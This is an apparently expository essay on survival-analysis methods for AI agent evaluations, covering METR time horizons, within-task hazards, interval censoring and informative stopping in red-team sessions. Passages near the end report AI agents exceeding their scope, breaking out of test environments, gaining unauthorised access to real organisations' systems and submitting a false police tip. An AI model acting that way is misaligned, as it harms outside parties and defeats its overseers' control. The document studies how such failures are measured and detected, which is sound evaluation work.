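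METR's tasks don't fit that picture perfectly. METR wants tasks that nobody could easily split into independent pieces, so it wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a thousand-hour task. The ratio is also a weak test. METR (2026) points out that the logistic curve has only two parameters, so an agent that improves on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The 15-minute figure therefore partly reflects how Claude did on tasks that take hours.

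In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull model. A shape parameter $\kappa$ (written $m$ earlier) below 1 means a falling hazard. Hamilton's estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Within two weeks, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because $\kappa$ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone didn't persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

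Here is what each curve predicts for an agent with a 60-minute horizon:

| Curve | Success on a 15-minute task | Success on a 4-hour task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 6% | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, $\kappa = 0.6$ | 74% | 20% | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |
| METR's curve, $\beta = 1$ | 80% | 20% | 15 minutes | 36 seconds |

The Weibull and METR's curve agree on the four-hour task, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. In Hamilton's fits, the factor was about 20, and METR's curve fitted slightly better overall. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR estimates that measuring one directly would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair.

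### Task length as a difficulty rating

A falling curve doesn't require anything to happen over time. In Hilton's alternative, a task is as hard as its hardest part, and a longer task is more likely to contain a very hard part. Suppose the task draws $n_T$ random numbers and the agent draws $n_M$ from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if the highest number of all is one of its own. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is

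$$\frac{n_M}{n_M+n_T}.$$

If $n_T$ is proportional to the human time $t$, this equals $1/(1+t/t_{50})$, which is METR's curve with $\beta = 1$. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which is related to Elo ratings, with the task as one of the players. The model has no hazard, and the order of the steps doesn't affect the result.

The model predicts a slope near 1 for every agent. Hilton found slopes from 0.71 to 1.13 for 14 AI models, 12 of them below 1, and a slope of 0.56 for people. Noisy human times would flatten the slopes, which could explain why most are below 1. Hilton doesn't think either the constant-hazard model or the rating model is complete. The first leaves out an agent's ability to recover from small errors, and the second leaves out failures on parts that are easier than the hardest one. Ord replied by suggesting a series of challenges of varying difficulty, and called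 his constant hazard a null hypothesis that he expected another model to outperform.

Nguyen and Fithian's results support the idea of a difficulty rating. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by 26 AI models. Tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A horizon that grows from 3 minutes to 30 therefore represents much less progress than one that grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

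The flat stretch more likely means that METR's 3-minute and 30-minute tasks happen to be about equally difficult. If it described survival, an agent that got through the second minute of a task would hardly ever fail before the thirtieth, which would be strange. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons.

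### The same curve from falling, constant or rising hazards

Even if agents do fail step by step, the curve can't show how the hazard changes within a task, because mixing tasks with different hazards can make the overall hazard fall, as mixing sessions did in the red-team data. With $\beta = 1$, METR's curve is exactly the mixed exponential model fitted to the ten sessions, in which each session had its own constant hazard. Ord warns in a footnote to his first paper that tasks of unequal difficulty could make the hazard appear to fall in this way.

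Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out how far the problem goes. Suppose a task has a frailty $Z$, which is higher for harder tasks, and that its cumulative hazard grows as a power of time. An agent then completes a task of length $t$ with probability

$$p = e^{-Z\,(t/s)^k},$$

where $s$ sets the scale and $k$ is the Weibull shape *within* a task, so a value above 1 means that the hazard rises as the agent works. The distribution of $Z$ can be anything, as long as it is the same for short and long tasks. METR's curve is the average of $p$ over that distribution.

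Zhao proves that a curve with slope $\beta$ can come from any $k \geq \beta$, but from no smaller $k$. A slope of 0.8, typical of the agents on Hilton's list, fits a hazard that falls within each task ($k = 0.8$), stays constant ($k = 1$) or rises ($k = 2$). All three produce exactly the same curve, however many tasks METR adds. The more steeply the hazard rises within each task, the more the tasks must differ to produce that curve.

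The same is true of a Weibull curve, so Hamilton's $\kappa$ of 0.6 shows only that $k$ is at least 0.6. Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard within each task, gave the tasks unequal difficulties, and got a fitted $\kappa$ of 0.53. Values from 0.6 to 0.9 are therefore not evidence that agents become more reliable as they work through a task.

A slope $\beta$ above 1 would show that $k$ is also above 1. The slope is above 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is 15 minutes and its 50% horizon is 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, so its slope is about 1.

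### What a second run adds

Repeated runs of the same task can separate these cases, because the runs share the task's difficulty. If two runs are independent apart from that, the chance that both succeed is

$$p^2 = e^{-2Z\,(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z\,(2^{1/k}t/s)^k}.$$

Two runs at length $t$ are as hard to get through as one run at length $2^{1/k}t$. So the curve for "both runs succeed" has the same shape as the ordinary curve, shifted by $1/k$ on METR's base-2 logarithmic axis. For a slope of 0.8, these are the values for tasks at the 50% horizon:

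| Hazard within a task | $k$ | Two runs are like one run on a task this much longer | Both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 2.4 times | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 2 times | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 1.4 times | 43% |

METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks range evenly from one success in six runs to five, two runs of the same task both succeed about 42% of the time. Comparing this with the table suggests a $k$ of about 1.8, which means a rising hazard.

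Other analyses of METR's data also find that runs of the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs agreed in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs with METR's fitted probabilities would have agreed in about 60%. Zhao also cites a study by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. That length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, but a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

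However, runs can agree for other reasons. If METR launches several at once and they share an infrastructure fault, they may all fail on a task that the agent could do. This makes tasks look more different than they are, and $k$ comes out too high.

### The prefix assumption

Even a perfect estimate of $k$ only describes how the success rate falls from short tasks to long ones. To interpret it as the hazard within one task, we have to assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the *prefix assumption*.

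Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 40% of 48-step tasks, and that all tasks of the same length are equally hard. Two explanations fit these figures. The hazard may rise steeply during the long tasks, so that 90% of runs get past step 24 but fewer than half of those finish. Or longer tasks may be harder from the first step, with a constant hazard throughout, so that 63% of runs get past step 24 and 63% of those finish. Distinguishing the two requires checking how many of the long runs get past step 24.

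More runs don't help test the prefix assumption, because each one gives only a result at the end of the task. Zhao proves that if a set of these results is compatible with the assumption, no statistic computed from them can show that it is false. A higher success rate on a longer task would refute the assumption. But if the assumption fails because early steps are harder in long tasks, the curve only gets steeper, which is still compatible with it.

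#### The same 24 steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption on an artificial task in which every step can be checked. The prompt gives a starting number and two lists. At each step the model multiplies the current value by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. The first 24 steps of a 48-step task are identical to the 24-step task, so any difference in accuracy on those steps must come from the longer task around them.

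Zhao ran four experiments, each on 100 new instances with eight runs at each length. Zhao wrote down the design and main analyses before collecting the data but didn't submit them to an outside registry. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer task for 65 of the instances and higher for 17.

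| Experiment | Model | Shared steps | Lengths compared | Drop in accuracy in the longer task, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
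| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

The prefix assumption failed every time. With the recommended settings, Qwen's extra errors on the longer task came late in the steps that the shorter and longer tasks shared. In steps 19 to 24, 1.8% of the runs that were still correct went wrong when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued.

Longer lists in the prompt seem to be the main cause of the drop. Zhao varied list length separately from the number of steps requested. Longer lists lowered Qwen's score by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, and asking for more steps made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists lowered the score by 16.9 points and asking for more steps lowered it by 11.4. For both models, the measured effect of asking for more steps includes the effect of a sentence that Zhao added to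 the shorter request. Some gpt-oss-20b runs gave no readable answer at the longer length, but the total drop is still at least 22.8 points if all of those runs count as correct.

The hazard also rose within the long tasks, at least for some instances. If a task's hazard never rises, the chance of getting through 48 steps is at least the square of the chance of getting through 24. In the pilot, the average success rate through step 48 was 49.5 percentage points below that minimum. This comparison uses two checks in the same run, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption.

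However, end-of-task results overstated the rise. With the two-run method, Zhao estimated $k$ at 5.2 from whole tasks of different lengths and 3.6 from checks within the 48-step runs. With the recommended settings, the estimates were 6.3 and 4.9, though that gap could be due to chance.

One result supports splitting long tasks into pieces. When Qwen started a new 24-step task from the correct value at step 24, its error rate on steps 25 to 48 fell to about that of a short task. Real projects rarely have a verified halfway answer, so someone would have to check the work at each split.

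The experiments tested two fairly small open models on arithmetic, not agents writing software. METR's longer tasks may not start with longer or more demanding inputs, and the number of steps requested isn't the same as human time. The experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail badly, but not whether it fails in METR's suite.

### METR's runs, reanalysed

Zhao also applied the two-run method to METR's public records, which come in two releases of 170 and 228 tasks. For GPT-5 on the larger release, $1/k$ is 0.46, with an interval of 0.27 to 0.76. A constant hazard would give 1, and this estimate corresponds to a $k$ of about 2.2. The table counts the leading models (those with a horizon of at least 100 minutes in Zhao's own fits) whose whole interval is below 1, which would mean a rising hazard:

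| Data used | 170-task release | 228-task release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

None of the main analyses produced an interval entirely above 1, so the repeated runs don't support the claim that hazards fall within a task. As Zhao says, this doesn't rule out a falling hazard.

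The case for a rising hazard is weaker than the first row suggests. The last row is the most worrying, because the result for the newer release disappears when tasks with expert-estimated times are excluded. Across all the models that Zhao could analyse in that release, the median $1/k$ was 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with measured times only and 0.98 with estimated times only. If neither kind of task shows such a strong rise alone, pooling them may create part of it. However, the three medians cover slightly different sets of models, and Zhao couldn't identify what caused the difference between them.

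Using only runs from different batches guards against faults that affect one batch, but not against anything that all batches share. The two releases also share 155 tasks, so they don't confirm each other independently. All of this depends on the prefix assumption. Without it, a $k$ above 1 may mean only that the difficulty of METR's tasks grows faster than the time people need for them.

METR could test whether its time-horizon curve is a survival curve by recording whether each run is still on track at a checkpoint fixed in advance, and by building short and long versions of some tasks with identical beginnings. Until then, it seems best to treat the curve as a description of how success varies across a particular set of tasks. We can use it to estimate how often an agent completes two-hour tasks like these, but not whether the agent is more likely to fail in its second hour than in its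 first.

### Horizons beyond the longest tasks

METR's curve shares a problem with Kaplan-Meier curves that never fall to one half. If an agent succeeds on more than half of even the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any task tested, and the estimate depends on the shape the curve is assumed to take beyond them.

The estimates have been moving in that direction for some time. METR's January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, or from a bit under half the estimate to more than five times it. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there are far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human times for the long ones are more often guesses. METR's release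 notes (2026) list 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the 228-task suite, up from 14 in the previous version. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

An invented example shows why the upper limit gets so large. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take people 16 hours, and an agent completes 70% of them. A constant hazard then puts the 50% horizon at 31 hours. METR's curve puts it at 46 hours with a slope of 0.8 and 66 hours with a slope of 0.6. All three estimates fit the results on 16-hour tasks equally well. The slope has to be estimated from shorter tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the same line.

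Sampling error adds to this. With 31 tasks, a measured success rate of 70% could easily reflect a true rate of 55% or 85%. At a slope of 0.8, those rates correspond to horizons of 21 and 140 hours. The lower horizon is close to the lengths of tasks the agent has attempted, while the upper one is almost entirely extrapolation. If the agent completed every task, the fit would give no finite horizon, because a longer horizon would always make the data more likely.

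The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, and METR has now added some. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest update on 20 November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR estimates that the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

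A working week is about 40 hours, and the longest tasks in the earlier suite took about 30. The new figure therefore depends heavily on the added tasks and on how well METR has estimated their human times. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as big as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the task times by the same factor does not change the growth rate. If the longest tasks have larger errors than the rest, though, the growth rate could be wrong too.

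When an agent's time horizon is longer than the longest tasks in its test suite, "more than 16 hours" would be a more accurate entry on the chart than a point with an error bar. It would also stop readers from ranking two models whose horizons are both beyond that limit.

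## Failures known only to lie between two checks

METR scores each agent run only at the end. Checking the agent's work during the run would help narrow down when it went wrong. Suppose an engineer checks a database every hour while an agent works on it. The records are intact at 2 p.m. and gone at 3 p.m., so the agent deleted them during that hour. The agent's failure time is *interval-censored*, meaning we know only that it lies between two checks.

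Coarse records also narrow a failure time only to an interval. If a team judges transcripts in batches of 20 turns and asks only whether each batch contains a harmful reply, it learns which batch contains one but not at which turn it occurred. If a red-teamer works eight hours a day and logs only that a jailbreak happened on the third day, the jailbreak took between 16 and 24 hours of work.

An error noticed late is interval-censored only if no record shows when it happened. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip on 18 July about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Despite the 81-day gap, the error has an exact date, so it isn't interval-censored. Late discovery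 still makes recent counts too low. Bouke describes an out-of-scope action that an OpenAI agent took on 18 June and the company detected on 11 August. A count of June's incidents made in July would have missed it.

### What each check adds to the likelihood

Let $l$ be the last check that found no failure and $r$ the first that found one. The probability that the failure falls between them is $S(l) - S(r)$. Korley (2025), in *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring*, lists the possible contributions to the likelihood:

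| What we know | Name | Adds to the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| No failure at $l$, failure by $r$ | interval-censored | $S(l) - S(r)$ |
| Failure already present at the first check, $r$ | left-censored | $1 - S(r)$ |
| No failure at the last check, $l$ | right-censored | $S(l)$ |
| Failure at exactly $t$ | exact | $f(t)$ |

A run is right-censored at its last clean check, which may be earlier than the time it stopped. If the last check was at hour 3 and the run ended 40 minutes later without another, the agent may have failed in those 40 minutes.

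If each run is checked only once, at time $c$, the results are *current-status data*. Each run contributes $1 - S(c)$ to the likelihood if the check finds a failure and $S(c)$ if it doesn't. Most agent-safety results have this form. *StepShield* (2026), which proposes scoring monitors on how early they catch a violation, criticises five existing benchmarks for giving only a yes-or-no verdict after the run ends.

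If every run has the same length, current-status data give one point on the survival curve. Runs of different lengths can give several points, provided the evaluator set the lengths in advance. Suppose 3 of 10 one-hour runs contain a failure, 2 of 10 two-hour runs and 6 of 10 four-hour runs. The share that have failed can't go down over time, so the best estimate pools the first two groups. It puts the share at 25% by hour 1, 25% by hour 2 and 60% by hour 4. (METR's scores would be data of this kind, with task length as the check time, if the prefix assumption held.)

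### Checking an agent every hour

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and fails after 60 minutes on average. It gives no sign of having failed, so the engineer finds out only at the next hourly check. The chance that a working agent fails within the next hour is $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63.2%. It therefore takes $1/0.632 = 1.58$ checks on average to find the failure, and the average detection time is 95 minutes.

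Using the middle of each interval takes 30 minutes off every time and gives an average of 65 minutes. The interval likelihood does better. For a hazard $\lambda$ per minute, a failure found at check $k$ contributes

$$e^{-60\lambda(k-1)} - e^{-60\lambda k} = e^{-60\lambda(k-1)}\left(1-e^{-60\lambda}\right).$$

If $\bar k$ is the average number of checks, the product over all runs is largest at

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{1}{60}\ln\left(1-\frac{1}{\bar k}\right).$$

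With $\bar k = 1.58$, this gives the correct rate of one failure per 60 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for other schedules, and its last column shows how much information is lost in the gaps between checks.

| Time between checks | Average detection time | Average midpoint | Interval likelihood | Runs needed to match 100 exactly timed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 68 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 101 |
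| 30 minutes | 76 minutes | 61 minutes | 60 minutes | 102 |
| 1 hour | 95 minutes | 65 minutes | 60 minutes | 109 |
| 2 hours | 139 minutes | 79 minutes | 60 minutes | 138 |
| 4 hours | 244 minutes | 124 minutes | 60 minutes | 329 |

Hourly checks reduce precision very little as long as the analysis accounts for them. With four-hour checks, 98% of failures are found at the first check, so the 60-minute estimate in the last row comes almost entirely from the assumption of a constant hazard.

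#### When midpoints are good enough

In this example the midpoint average is too high by a fraction of roughly $x^2/12$, where $x$ is the time between checks divided by the true mean. Checking at least three times per average lifetime keeps the error below 1%. *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* notes that midpoints also work with existing software and have a formula for their standard errors, whereas Turnbull's method, described below, needs custom code and resampling.

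Midpoints are also fine for estimating the share of runs that have failed by the end of a test, because moving a failure within its interval doesn't change whether it happened by the last check. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* shows that midpoints give an unbiased recurrence rate at the end of a trial if censoring is independent, but warns that they can mislead at early times. With hourly checks, midpoints imply that no agent fails in its first half hour, when 39% do.

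Using midpoints is riskier when comparing groups checked on different schedules. If one team checks its agent hourly and another checks the same agent every four hours, the midpoints average 65 and 124 minutes, and the agent seems almost twice as reliable in the second team's data. *A unified nonparametric fiducial approach to interval-censored data* (2021) cites simulations by Law and Brookmeyer in which using midpoints failed to keep a test's false-positive rate at its intended level.

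Using midpoints can also give misleading regression results. *Semiparametric accelerated failure time models with time-varying covariates under partly interval censoring* simulated 200 data sets of 100 subjects in one setting. For two of the three coefficients, the 95% intervals based on midpoints never contained the true value, while those based on the interval likelihood contained it 97% and 81% of the time.

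### Turnbull's estimator

The Kaplan-Meier method needs to know how many runs were unbroken just before each failure, and interval-censored data don't provide this. Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, gave a method that handles overlapping intervals and assumes no shape for the curve. Here are five invented agent runs, checked at irregular hours:

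| Run | Last clean check | First check to find a failure | When the failure happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | hour 2 | between 0 and 2 |
| 2 | hour 1 | hour 5 | between 1 and 5 |
| 3 | hour 4 | hour 6 | between 4 and 6 |
| 4 | hour 3 | none | after 3 |
| 5 | hour 8 | none | after 8 |

We first find where the probability can go. We list the start and end of every interval in order and keep each stretch that runs from a start to an end with no other start or end in between. This leaves hours 1 to 2, hours 4 to 5, and everything after hour 8.

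No other period gets any probability, because moving that probability into one of these stretches would always raise the likelihood. For example, a failure in the first hour is compatible only with run 1, whereas a failure between hours 1 and 2 is compatible with both runs 1 and 2.

Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the probabilities of failing in the three stretches. Each run contributes the total probability of the stretches it could have failed in, so

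$$L = p_1\,(p_1+p_2)\,p_2\,(p_2+p_3)\,p_3.$$

To maximise this, Turnbull starts from a guess, such as one third each, and improves it repeatedly:

1. Divide each run among its possible stretches in proportion to the current probabilities. Run 1 goes entirely to the first stretch, run 3 to the second and run 5 to the third. Run 2 is half in the first and half in the second, and run 4 is half in the second and half in the third.
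2. Add up the shares and divide by the number of runs. The totals are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the new probabilities are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30.
3. Repeat with the new probabilities. The next two rounds give 0.286, 0.429 and 0.286, then 0.280, 0.440 and 0.280.

The values settle at 0.276, 0.447 and 0.276. Estimated survival is therefore 1 up to hour 1, 0.72 from hour 2 to hour 4, and 0.28 from hour 5 to hour 8. Between hours 1 and 2, between hours 4 and 5, and after hour 8, the curve could fall in any way without changing the likelihood. Software may draw a straight line across these gaps, but *Causal mediation analysis for time-to-event outcomes on the Restricted Mean Survival Time* describes that as an approximation. The estimated median is between 4 and 5 hours. A Kaplan-Meier curve based on detection times would put it at 6 hours.

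The part between hours 2 and 4 is flat because, with only five runs, the likelihood happens to be highest when all the probability falls outside those hours. It doesn't mean that agents are safe then.

Turnbull's method usually converges quickly, but he gives an exception with three stretches. One of the probabilities should be zero, but after $k$ rounds the estimate is still $1/(3+k)$. A rule that stops when no value changes by more than 0.0001 would stop while that estimate is still about 0.01.

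The estimate can also need many runs. *Fast approximations of pseudo-observations in the context of right-censoring and interval-censoring* (2021) cites proofs that its error can shrink with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error can take eight times as many runs instead of the usual four. Turnbull notes that the standard theory applies if the possible failure times form a fixed, finite set. It also applies if every run shares the same few check times.

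A shared schedule also makes the calculation much simpler. If every run has the same check times and misses none until it ends, the intervals don't partly overlap. A Kaplan-Meier calculation using the check number as the time variable then gives the same survival estimates at each check as Turnbull's method. But we learn nothing about survival between checks. Checking half the runs on the hour and half on the half hour would give estimates every 30 minutes with no extra checks per run, though each estimate would be noisier.

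### Attempts, turns and batches

Attempts are a discrete time scale, so a jailbreak on attempt 7 has an exact failure time, not one rounded from somewhere between attempts 6 and 7. The probability of a first break at attempt $k$ is exactly $S(k-1) - S(k)$ and needs no interval correction. The same applies to the strategies that Talokar and colleagues counted and the 20 decision steps in the simulations by Bogdanov and colleagues.

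If a judge reports only whether a batch of attempts contains a success, the analysis needs to account for not knowing which attempt succeeded first. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, the true average is 20 attempts to the first success. In batches of ten, recording the last attempt of the first successful batch gives an average of 24.9, and recording the middle gives 20.4. A first success in the second batch should instead contribute $S(10) - S(20)$ to the likelihood. If the judge labels every reply separately, the exact attempt is known even if all the labels arrive at once.

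Regular checks on a continuous clock also produce a hazard for each check, $h_j = 1 - S(t_j)/S(t_{j-1})$. If a covariate $x$ multiplies the underlying hazard by $e^{\beta x}$, as in the Cox model, then

$$\log\left[-\log(1-h_j)\right] = \alpha_j + \beta x.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the logarithm of the baseline cumulative hazard added between the two checks. With this formula, $e^\beta$ is a hazard ratio even if the checks are far apart. The logistic regression that Bogdanov and colleagues used gives an odds ratio instead, which suits a clock that really moves in steps.

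### Checkpoints and audits in AI evaluations

Some evaluations avoid this problem by checking after every action. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) did this with a coding agent, running hidden tests whose results the agent never saw and recording the first time the code passed. These tests also caught cases where a later action broke code that had passed, which a single check at the end would have missed.

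Interval censoring assumes that a failure is still visible at the next check. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, a safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions in agents' logs, 75% of them irreversible. An agent could have undone some of the others before anyone inspected its work, and we would need to read the log to find those.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) records which intermediate checkpoints a security agent reaches, to show where progress stops. Failure times are exact if measured in checkpoints reached, but in steps or tokens we would know only that the failure came after the last checkpoint reached and before the run ended. An agent that ran out of budget while still making progress would be right-censored at its last checkpoint, unless someone had confirmed a later state.

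Outsiders have even less information about many evaluations. Bouke found that only 26 of 102 agent-safety evaluations released step-by-step records, and six of those released only some of them. An interval analysis could change median failure times, hazards, and comparisons between evaluations with different inspection schedules, but it wouldn't change the headline success rate of a benchmark with one common budget.

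Nobody seems to have applied Turnbull's estimator to a red-team campaign or a set of agent runs yet. The closest example is *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026), which studies when a cheap model should hand an unfinished task to a stronger one. Lei and Huang run both models from the start. If only the strong one succeeds, a "teacher" reads the cheap model's log and marks a range of steps, such as 6 to 8, when a handoff could have helped.

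Lei and Huang also use $S(l) - S(r)$ for each range, but they measure time as a running total of warning signs, such as repeated or invalid actions, and assume a log-normal distribution. The event they time is a useful handoff, which may come well before or after an unrecoverable error. On 274 household tasks in a text-based simulator, their method solved 159, compared with 137 for handoffs at a fixed step with about the same cost. But handing over at nearby steps could work as well as at the steps the teacher marked, so the ranges may be weak evidence of the exact timing.

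Evaluators can often narrow an interval afterwards, which doctors usually can't. If a team saves the agent's state at every step and a failure is permanent, it can check the middle of the interval, then the middle of whichever half contains the failure, and so on. Six checks are enough to find the exact step among 64. This is worth trying before any of the methods above.

### Checks triggered by suspicion

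All these methods assume that the check times give no information about the failure time beyond the fact that it lies between them. According to *A Bayesian accelerated failure time model for interval censored three-state screening outcomes* (2021), this assumption holds if the schedule is fixed in advance or generated independently of the event, and standard methods give biased results when the assumption doesn't hold. The timing of the next check can depend on the results of earlier checks, but it can't depend on other signs that the agent has just failed.

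*Discrimination performance in illness-death models with interval-censored disease data* points out that the problem arises in medicine when patients visit a clinic early because they feel ill. A similar problem arises when supervisors of agents open a log because a run looks odd.

Suppose the agent in the hourly example sets off an alarm every time it fails, and the engineer looks immediately. A failure at 2:10 would go into the data as lying between 2:00 and 2:10. The interval likelihood would allow for a failure at any time in those ten minutes, although it happened at the end of them. Over many runs, the estimated average time to failure would be 46 minutes instead of 60. Here the alarm time is the failure time and should contribute $f(t)$ to the likelihood.

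If only some failures set off the alarm, each silent one found at the next scheduled check still contributes $S(l) - S(r)$ to the likelihood. This works if the share of silent failures stays the same throughout a run. *Modelling longitudinal binary outcomes with outcome dependent observation times* similarly models routine visits and visits due to symptoms separately in a malaria study.

Reviewers make a different error if they read only the suspicious runs and count the rest as clean. If 30 of 100 runs fail and half of the failures look suspicious, the reviewers find 15 and report a failure rate of 15%. If they also read a random sample of the other 85 runs, they would find that about 18% of those had failed.

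News from outside can also prompt an audit. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing its own transcripts two days later. Among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, it found six that had led to unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. The timing of this audit is less of a problem than it would be if an alarm from a particular run had prompted it, because the audit covered runs that had not looked suspicious.

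A clean audit result may still not be final. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic later searched far more widely and found four models that had reached the open internet, one more than it had found in July. Bouke's list includes an incident from January that Anthropic disclosed in September. If a check can miss a failure, the true failure time may be earlier than the last clean check, as *Time‐Dependent Predictive Accuracy Metrics in the Context of Interval Censoring* notes about medical examinations.

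In Lei and Huang's method, the teacher chooses each range after reading the whole run, which raises a related problem. They warn that the ranges may therefore contain information that their likelihood leaves out, and they use that likelihood only to train a handoff rule.

*Longitudinal studies that use data collected as part of usual care* recommends setting check times in advance. If that isn't possible, it suggests testing what predicts when checks happen and using a method that accounts for it, such as giving less weight to observations from periods when checks were more likely. For agent runs, this requires a log of every check, including those that found no failure, and the reason for each.

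## Stopping that depends on the chance of failure

If an engineer opens an agent's log because the run looks odd, the check times depend on the failure. A similar problem arises when a tester ends a session because of how it is going. If red-teamers give up on hard targets, for example, censoring is no longer independent of the time to failure, and the resulting error can be larger than the one Kaplan-Meier curves and hazard models were meant to fix.

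### What independent censoring means

Take all the sessions that are still running and unbroken at hour 2, and suppose some testers stop then. Censoring is *independent* if the sessions that stop have the same future hazard as the sessions that continue, at hour 2 and at every other time. In symbols, for any stopping time $s$ and any later time $t$,

$$P(T > t \mid \text{stopped unbroken at } s) = P(T > t \mid T > s).$$

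Overgaard and Hansen (2019), in *On the assumption of independent right censoring*, call this non-prognostic censoring and prove that it is slightly stronger than the Kaplan-Meier method requires. The estimate converges to the true curve if and only if the hazard among sessions still under test equals the hazard among all the sessions that would be unbroken if nobody had stopped. The two conditions differ only when errors cancel. For example, the sessions stopped at hour 1 might be easier than average from hour 2 on, while those stopped at hour 2 are harder by an offsetting amount. Nobody could plan for that, so it makes sense to aim for non-prognostic censoring.

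The condition may hold within groups even if it fails overall. Suppose experts always stop at ten hours and novices at five. The sessions that stop at five hours then have a lower hazard than the ones that continue, because novices ran them. But within each group everyone stops at the same time, so an analysis that separates the two groups meets the condition. Censoring is *informative* if stopping is still related to the chance of failure after conditioning on everything the analysis includes.

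People also use "informative" more loosely. Topol writes of his ten-try experiment that "this censoring is informative", because resisting every attack is some evidence that a model is robust. That is true, but the censoring is non-informative in the technical sense, since every unbroken prompt got the same ten tries.

### Two mirror cases

Suppose half of the targets break at a rate of 0.2 per hour and the other half at 0.02. If every attacker worked for ten hours or until a break, the share of targets broken would be

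$$\tfrac12\left(1-e^{-2}\right) + \tfrac12\left(1-e^{-0.2}\right) = 52\%.$$

Now suppose the attackers can tell which targets are hard and abandon all of them at hour 2. By then 18% of all targets have broken, so $\hat S(2) = 0.816$. Only easy targets remain under attack after that, and a share $e^{-0.2\times 8} = 0.202$ of them survive the next eight hours. The Kaplan-Meier estimate applies that share to everyone, which gives

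$$\hat S(10) = 0.816 \times 0.202 = 0.165,$$

or 84% broken. The attack success rate, which counts the abandoned targets as unbroken, is 45%. It is 7 points too low, while the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 31 points too high.

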